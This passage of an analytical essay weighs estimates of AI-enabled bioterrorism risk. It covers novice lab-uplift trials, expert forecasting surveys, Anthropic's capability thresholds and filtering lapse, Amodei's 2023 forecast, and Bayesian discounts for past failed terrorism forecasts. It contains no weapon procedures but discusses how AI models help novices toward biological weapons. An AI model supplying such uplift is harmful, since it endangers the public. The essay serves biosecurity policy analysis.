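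Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents saw the result and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. This is a small change for people who had expected five times as many successes with AI, but it is defensible because the question included laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with novices, and asked about 2028, when the models will be much better than those of 2025.

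The respondents also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found a stronger result, in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate was 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### Newer models, few new trials

Those forecasts may be too low, because the models caused some of the failures in 2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with AI. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group used materials and a method that could have worked. Models had often given wrong advice about these choices, which required analysis but no manual skill. Of the 29, 12 (41%) completed the task.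 If all 60 people who began the task had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12.

That calculation is optimistic, since the people who got the planning right may also have been better at the physical lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift. Another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), argues more generally that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard. The 41% is consistent with that, although it comes from one task in a supplied laboratory.

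A large laboratory trial of the latest models would be the best evidence, but such trials are slow. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) compares uplift studies and includes only two other controlled laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift. The other found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to be conclusive. The computer-based trial with the 4.16-fold improvement also used models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

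Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3, in a November 2026 trial that asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, although it acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant. The small sample was a reason to withhold that conclusion. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

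Comparing a new model with a rival measures only marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds to what is already available. If every company shows that its model is slightly more helpful than the last one, total risk can rise a long way without any release looking dangerous.

### The companies' own ratings

*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, notes that the company assesses both kinds of risk. Its ratings use two thresholds. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It meets the higher one, CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can in effect replace rare experts.

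Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, places the model at CB-1 but short of CB-2, and notes some uncertainty about that judgement. The public gets Fable, which blocks dangerous requests in biology, while vetted users can apply for Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

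CB-1 describes what an AI model could do for someone who wanted a weapon, so it corresponds to L and perhaps O in Righetti's model, but not to R. Anthropic does judge the overall danger, but in words. Its assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which *CB Threat Models* summarises, rated the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Nobody can convert that phrase to an annual rate or score it later. It could mean one in 100 or one in 100,000, and it might cover both of Righetti's figures, 0.15% and 1.0%.

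A rating that takes safeguards into account also depends on whether the company has switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The contractors are unlikely to be terrorists, but a risk model that assumes working filters would have been wrong about those conversations.

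AI companies could also improve the estimates with evidence of what their users ask for. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse it had disrupted since December 2025. The report included five biological cases, all involving scientists whose research could have supported weapons development, according to the physician Céline Gounder (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Such research can have peaceful purposes, so the cases do not establish that anyone intended an attack. They also can't provide a value for R, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable examples and sees only its own users. But a count of users who clearly wanted a weapon, pooled across companies, would be a better basis for estimating R than two historical cases and a comparison with presidential assassins.

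### Amodei's 2023 forecast

One prominent warning about AI capabilities covered a period that ended in July 2026. In July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI models could supply some of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing knowledge and enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack, unless suitable guardrails were in place.

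He was forecasting what models would be able to do, so the absence of an attack does not show he was wrong. The forecast can still be checked despite his condition about guardrails, because evaluators can test a model with its safeguards removed. But he did not give a probability for "substantial risk". If he meant 30%, his Brier score would be 0.49 if the capability arrived and 0.09 if it did not.

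If by missing pieces he meant knowledge, he was largely right. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold in April 2026, three months before the deadline. Anthropic is his own company, so its judgment should be treated with caution, but the test scores that surprised outside experts also support it.

If he meant everything a novice needs to succeed, nobody has shown that he was right. At the two-year mark, novices with the best models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them. By the three-year mark, the models had improved a great deal, but no large trial had tested them with novices in a laboratory. The fairest judgment is that he was right about knowledge, while the question of practical ability remains open. Repeating the Active Site trial with models from the first half of 2026 could still answer much of that question.

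## What discount the record justifies for AI risk estimates

The decades without a catastrophic attack can lower an estimate of the risk of AI-enabled terrorism directly, as evidence about how often attacks happen, or indirectly, as evidence that people who estimate this danger tend to exaggerate it. The direct effect is very small. In the survey behind *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. Leaving aside Covid-19, whose origin is disputed, no such epidemic has happened in the last 25 years. That record is 93% probable at 0.3% a year and 69% probable at 1.5%, so it favours the lower rate by only about 1.35 to 1. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower their average estimate from 0.9% a year to 0.81%.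 Even if the alternative to 1.5% were a rate of zero, it would take about 46 years without such an epidemic to halve the odds of the 1.5% rate (ln 2/0.015).

This calculation is also too generous, because the 1.5% describes a world with capable AI models. The years before those models existed are evidence about it only if we already know how much AI multiplies the old rate. OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, about 20 months before December 2026. Twenty months without a catastrophe favour 0.3% over 1.5% by only 1.02 to 1. Any sizeable discount therefore has to come from what the old warnings show about the people who make such estimates.

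### The overestimation factor

Suppose people who warn about WMD terrorism state rates that are k times the true rate, where k is the overestimation factor. If k is 1, they were right and the world was lucky to avoid a catastrophic attack. If k is 100, a stated rate of 7% a year corresponds to a true rate of 0.07%.

Allison's forecasts are the best evidence about k, because he gave numbers and deadlines and both deadlines have passed. At 7.1% a year, his two decades should have produced 1.43 attacks on average. The table applies Bayes' rule, starting with equal probabilities for k values of 1, 10 and 100.

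| k | True annual rate | Attacks expected in two decades | Chance of no attack | Probability of this k before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 1.43 | 24% | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.71% | 0.14 | 87% | 33% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.01 | 99% | 33% | 47% |

Two decades without an attack lower this person's expected rate from 2.6% a year to 1.1%, a 2.3-fold discount. The final figure is 6.2 times lower than Allison's 7.1%, but much of that gap existed before this update, because the person already thought there was a two-thirds chance that Allison was exaggerating at least tenfold.

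The commission's missed prediction is not independent of Allison's, because its five years fall inside his first decade and he was a member of the commission. Treating the two as independent raises the discount from 2.3 to 3.4, which is too much. Counting each calendar year once, and using the commission's higher rate for the years it covered, gives a discount of 2.8.

The reduction depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who began 80% sure that Allison was right, and split the rest equally between his overstating the danger by a factor of 10 and by a factor of 100, would lower their expected rate by a factor of 1.5. As long as he did not understate the danger, the two decades without an attack can't justify lowering it by a factor of more than 4.2 (1/0.24), whatever the starting probabilities.

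The missed forecasts are also nearly useless for measuring a large exaggeration. Two quiet decades are only 1.14 times as probable if Allison's stated rate is 100 times too high as if it is 10 times too high. It would take about 470 quiet years to favor the larger factor by 20 to 1. Anyone who wants to divide an estimate by 10 or 100 needs an argument that does not rest on the missed forecasts.

### How much carries over

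Allison's errors matter for AI estimates only if the two have the same causes. Let t be the chance that AI estimates share his k, and suppose that otherwise they have an unrelated k with the same starting probabilities. The discount is then:

1 / (1 − t + t/2.3)

With t at one half, the discount is 1.4. With t at a quarter, it is 1.2.

One reason to keep t low is that Allison never explained how he got 51%, and attributed the later forecast to his gut, so a critic of "more likely than not" can only dispute the overall number. An estimate like Righetti's has six parameters that a critic can dispute separately. If the figure for laboratory success turns out to be five times too high, the critic can correct it and leave the others alone.

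Itemising an estimate does not guarantee its accuracy, however. Bunn itemised his model of nuclear terrorism too, and arrived at 3% a year, close to the unexplained average in Lugar's survey. Righetti cites Bunn and Mueller as people who reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. An author who expects a high estimate can reach it by choosing a slightly high value at every step. If each of four multiplied parameters is 1.8 times its true value, the result is more than ten times too high.

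The AI estimates also start much lower, at around 1% a year, compared with the 7% to 14% that Allison and the commission implied. Righetti's figure without AI, 0.15%, is about a fiftieth of Allison's rate. It covers a narrower set of events, only epidemics that are caused by very small groups and kill more than 10,000 people, but it would still be odd to assume that it is as exaggerated as a 7% estimate. Dividing 0.15% by 100 would imply one such epidemic about every 67,000 years.

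Some recent forecasts are higher. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months predicting catastrophes and trying to persuade each other. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biorisk expert expected two biological attacks by non-state groups that each killed at least 1,000 people by 2050. That is about 7% a year, the same as Allison's rate. The superforecasters expected one, or about 3.6% a year. For attacks that killed at least 100,000, the superforecasters expected 0.038, or about 0.14% a year, and the experts' median was zero. A sceptic therefore has good reason to apply Allison's discount to the forecasts of smaller attacks, but much less reason to apply it to the forecasts of larger ones.

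Old and new forecasters also tend to infer what terrorists will do from what they could do. Many of the old warnings started from al-Qaeda's interest in a bomb and the poor security of nuclear material, and treated an attack as likely. AI estimates start from what people can learn from models, and nearly half of the increase in Righetti's estimate depends on the assumption that more people will attempt an attack if they are more likely to succeed.

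Some evidence suggests that today's forecasters do this less crudely. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 50% of the volunteers succeeded at the core tasks. The median estimate of the annual risk of a large outbreak was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded. A success rate ten times higher thus raised the estimated risk only about fourfold, so the respondents evidently thought that other obstacles would remain. The question also covered accidents, which explains part of the gap between the two increases.

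The same survey is better evidence about AI estimates than Allison's forecasts are, because it covers AI and its predictions could be checked within months. The median respondent overestimated the success rate of novices with AI fivefold, and after seeing the result the group lowered its median estimate of outbreak risk by a factor of 1.5. That modest discount applies to forecasts of how much AI models will help novices, but not to Righetti's 1.0%, which already assumes that a trial has found a large effect. The trial's weak result makes that assumption less likely to hold, though newer models may make it more likely again.

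### Using the record twice

An estimate may already account for the quiet decades, and discounting it again for them would count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst starts with Kristof's expectations, which average 2.5% a year, and lowers the figure to 1.54% after 25 quiet years. A reader who then divides by 2.3 because nothing has happened gets 0.67%. The analyst's own method would give that figure only after about 110 quiet years.

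A simple test is to ask which parts of an estimate would have been higher if a catastrophic attack had happened. In Righetti's model, one such part is the share of people who try, which he based partly on two past attackers in 30 years. Another is the share who could manage everything outside the laboratory. For this share, he consulted a database of 581 attempts by non-state groups and individuals to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Of the 48 lone individuals who sought biological agents, ten succeeded. He also used studies of how often lone terrorists give themselves away, one of which found that 26% divulged specific plans. He then raised his figures because someone skilled enough to succeed in a laboratory is probably better than the average terrorist at the other steps.

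Those two parameters therefore already reflect the historical record, and lowering them again for the same reason would count it twice. The number of people with science degrees comes from headcounts, but the laboratory success rates come largely from expert judgement, so a discount for overconfident experts should apply to those rates. Righetti found that experts' answers spanned several orders of magnitude, and members of one earlier panel of 12 experts had put a novice's chance of success anywhere from 0% to 5%.

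Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also knew about the quiet record. Williams reports that most of them counted only attacks that would have met the question's criteria, which gave a historical rate of zero for most questions about the use of biological weapons. But the final forecasts included the 7% a year for attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, so a starting rate of zero did not stop forecasters from giving much higher estimates. If the risk had been 7% a year for the past 25 years, there would have been only a 17% chance of seeing no such attack. Forecasters who apply such a figure only from now on must believe that the danger has recently risen sharply, and it is fair to ask them why.

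### Arguments for a much larger discount

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained case that estimates of biological risk are inflated. He disputes the estimate by Toby Ord, another philosopher, of a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) examines Ord's arguments for that figure and finds that most of them are familiar facts which sceptics also accept. Laboratories have leaked and technology is spreading, but concluding that civilisation will end requires a further argument. Thorstad replies that "questions are not arguments" when Ord asks what happens once so many people can create a pandemic that they include a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

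Thorstad also accuses Ord of selecting frightening details. Ord reports that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists and stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. Thorstad quotes a leading specialist's judgement, which Ord leaves out, that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. More generally, Thorstad argues that probabilities can be far smaller than people imagine. If an event could have a probability of one in a billion, then an estimate of one in 30 needs strong evidence, and describing it as "only 3%" does not make it cautious.

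This would justify a very large discount for Ord's figure, but most of that discount does not apply to estimates of mass-casualty terrorism. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* noted that Thorstad writes mainly about extinction, and that AI could make deadly bioterrorism easier even if the risk of extinction stayed tiny. Thorstad observes that nobody thinks pandemics like Covid-19 or the 1918 influenza have a one in 30 chance of ending civilisation. That is a good reply to Ord, but it has little bearing on mass-casualty estimates, because Covid-19 killed millions, far more than the 10,000 deaths in Righetti's definition of an epidemic.

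The tournament's results suggest that people who disagree widely about the risk of extinction may disagree much less about a disaster that kills hundreds of millions. The superforecasters' median chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 was 0.8%, and the biorisk experts' was 3%, about four times as high. For human extinction, the medians were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and they probably leaned towards higher estimates because the organisers had recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk.

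Some of Thorstad's case applies to AI risk estimates. The Soviet programme's failures are relevant to any biological attack. So is the scepticism of the specialists he cites, who expect terrorists to use poor strains and crude methods and to kill far fewer people than the popular scenarios suggest. But those specialists were writing before AI models could advise anyone, and Thorstad's claim that most experts agree with them rests largely on a few papers and an expert panel. Their arguments support lower values for particular steps, such as the chance that a release starts an epidemic, but don't justify dividing the total estimate by any specific factor.

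The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize forecasts of this kind more generally in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, deducing it from a reliable theory, or relying on a good track record. In their view, human extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the past, and no theory predicts it. They argue that a good track record can't justify the probability either, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who overestimate very small risks.

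Their proof is a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always states it, while the second never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ on only one question in 100, and then only slightly. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

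Those numbers are so large because nearly all the questions are about ordinary events. A test made up entirely of rare events would detect exaggeration much faster. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in 10,000, probably none will happen. If 1% were the true probability, there would be only a 5% chance of that. But forecasters of WMD terrorism don't have 300 independent cases, because they were all forecasting the same history.

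Narayanan and Kapoor give further reasons why estimates of AI risk may be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for a 0% forecast of something that then happens, which may tempt unsure forecasters to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that estimates may also be too low for other reasons, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That is a defensible political principle, since governments should justify burdensome restrictions, but it is not evidence that the true probability is low, and an unreliable estimate could be too low as well as too high.

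Unlike AI extinction, bioterrorism also has a history of smaller cases. The same essay accepts estimates of asteroid risk because scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Hundreds of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons and a long record of natural epidemics are a much poorer basis for estimates than asteroid counts, but much better than nothing. The objection is strongest for the parts of the AI estimates that have no precedent, above all how many more people would attempt bioterrorism if they had expert help.

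*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, called the existing studies "nascent, often speculative" and found that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That was a fair assessment in 2024, but developers have since released far more capable models, and researchers have run the laboratory trial that was then missing. The review sensibly concluded that the field needed better experiments, which can show where an estimate is wrong instead of just lowering it, as a blanket discount does.

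### Arguments for hardly any discount

Anyone who accepts Amodei's account of the past can dismiss the earlier failed forecasts. On that account, attacks were rare because the people who wanted to kill lacked the skill, which AI now supplies. Allison was wrong about a world without such help, so his record isn't evidence about a world with it. The case is stronger because most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Estimates that cover only lone amateurs omit the attackers those experts fear most, so they may understate the total danger even if every number in them is slightly too high.

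Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. So the overestimation factor for AI capabilities has recently been below 1.

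Neither argument removes the discount completely. If AI has changed the danger, the years without a catastrophic attack no longer show the current rate, but they don't support any particular new rate either. Estimating one still requires judging how many people will try and how many will succeed, and Allison's failed predictions are evidence about how well experts make such judgments. Forecasters underestimated AI's mathematics scores, but that doesn't mean they are underestimating attacks. They have erred in the opposite direction on laboratory work, and using AI to cause an epidemic would take both laboratory work and the kind of knowledge that written tests measure.

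These considerations put t above zero but well below 1. If t is between a quarter and one half, the missed forecasts justify dividing an AI estimate by about 1.2 to 1.4. Someone who thinks today's forecasters are just like Allison can defend dividing by 2.3. These factors are small compared with the stated uncertainty in the AI estimates. The top of Righetti's 90% range with AI is more than 80 times the bottom.

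### Are accurate forecasters less worried?

If the most accurate forecasters consistently gave lower risk estimates, that would be a reason, independent of Allison, for a larger discount. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that this would be hard to establish, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

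The tournament has since provided a first test, because 38 of its 172 questions, on subjects from biological weapons to the price of hydrogen, now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each person's accuracy on those questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

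That removes one popular argument for a discount, that superforecasters give lower risk estimates and are better at forecasting. Their estimates are lower, but on these questions they were no more accurate than experts answering within their own fields. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, and a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will do well on such questions until a catastrophe happens. The study had only 38 questions, few of them about disasters, so it is weak evidence that accuracy and worry are unrelated, but better evidence that accuracy cannot yet settle the dispute.

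The survey about the Active Site trial points slightly towards lower estimates. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, against 0.3% for all respondents. Once respondents had seen the results, the medians were 0.10% and 0.2%. Following the best predictors would mean dividing the group's estimate by about two. But the middle half of all respondents' estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread, and respondents' accuracy in predicting the trial explained little of it. The researchers also acknowledge that the cut-off of 15 people was arbitrary.

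### What a discount changes

Righetti valued the extra deaths from AI-enabled attacks, without further safeguards, at about $100 billion a year. A discount that applies equally to the risk with and without AI reduces this loss by the same proportion. The last column of the table uses the survey result that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

| Discount | Extra expected deaths per year | Expected loss per year | Loss that safeguards would prevent |
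|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| 2.3 | 5,200 | $43 billion | $39 billion |
| 10 | 1,200 | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 100 | 120 | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |

Whether the discount matters depends on what a measure costs. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards cost $2 billion a year. They would be worth having at a discount of 2.3 or 10, and would stop being worthwhile only above 45. If they cost $20 billion a year, perhaps because they delayed useful medical research, a discount of 4.5 would rule them out. Allison's two decades support a factor of at most 4.2, so the missed forecasts alone could not justify rejecting the $2 billion safeguards. At $20 billion, the decision depends on the other arguments.

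A decision-maker who is unsure of k should also average the loss over the possible values of k instead of using only the most likely one. In the earlier example, the most likely overestimation factor was 100, which would cut the loss to $1 billion. But the 11% chance that the forecasters were right adds about $11 billion, and the average over all three values is about $16 billion. (This is lower than $43 billion because it reflects the person's initial suspicion of the forecasters as well as the decades of missed forecasts.) Someone who is almost 90% sure that a risk estimate is at least ten times too high can therefore still have good reason to spend billions on reducing the risk.

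Conclusions that depend on a fixed threshold are more sensitive to the discount. Righetti points out that his $100 billion estimate meets the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Discounting it by even a factor of 1.2 would put it below that threshold, and so would using the median answers of his reviewers, who expected half as many extra deaths. The estimate's range is so wide that a company should not let its safeguards depend on which side of $100 billion the central figure falls.

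Allison played down the difference between 51% and 15% partly because he thought the costs of acting were "modest". He is right about cheap measures. Assuming half a million deaths per attack, 51% over ten years implies about 36,000 expected deaths a year, and 15% implies about 8,000. Either figure is more than enough to justify converting a research reactor to stop using bomb-grade uranium.

But some of the measures he praised were expensive. In the same article, he credits a doubling of the intelligence agencies' budgets, a threefold increase in the FBI's, and a military campaign that struck at least seven Muslim-majority countries and, by his own account, made new enemies. Whether measures like those were justified could easily depend on a fourfold difference in the danger. He also compares two high numbers. His argument would be much harder to make if the choice were between 51% and 0.5%,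 and the missed forecasts cannot rule out the lower figure.

The accuracy of AI risk estimates matters more for some policies than for others. Manheim told Transformer that the vast majority of things that should be done to reduce biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Checking orders for synthetic DNA and keeping public health agencies able to trace an outbreak would help against natural epidemics, laboratory accidents or ordinary criminals, so these measures can be worthwhile even if the AI estimates are 100 times too high. By contrast, restricting the release of open models would heavily burden businesses and researchers, and most of its benefit depends on the disputed risk. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that for such a policy, the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk matters a great deal.
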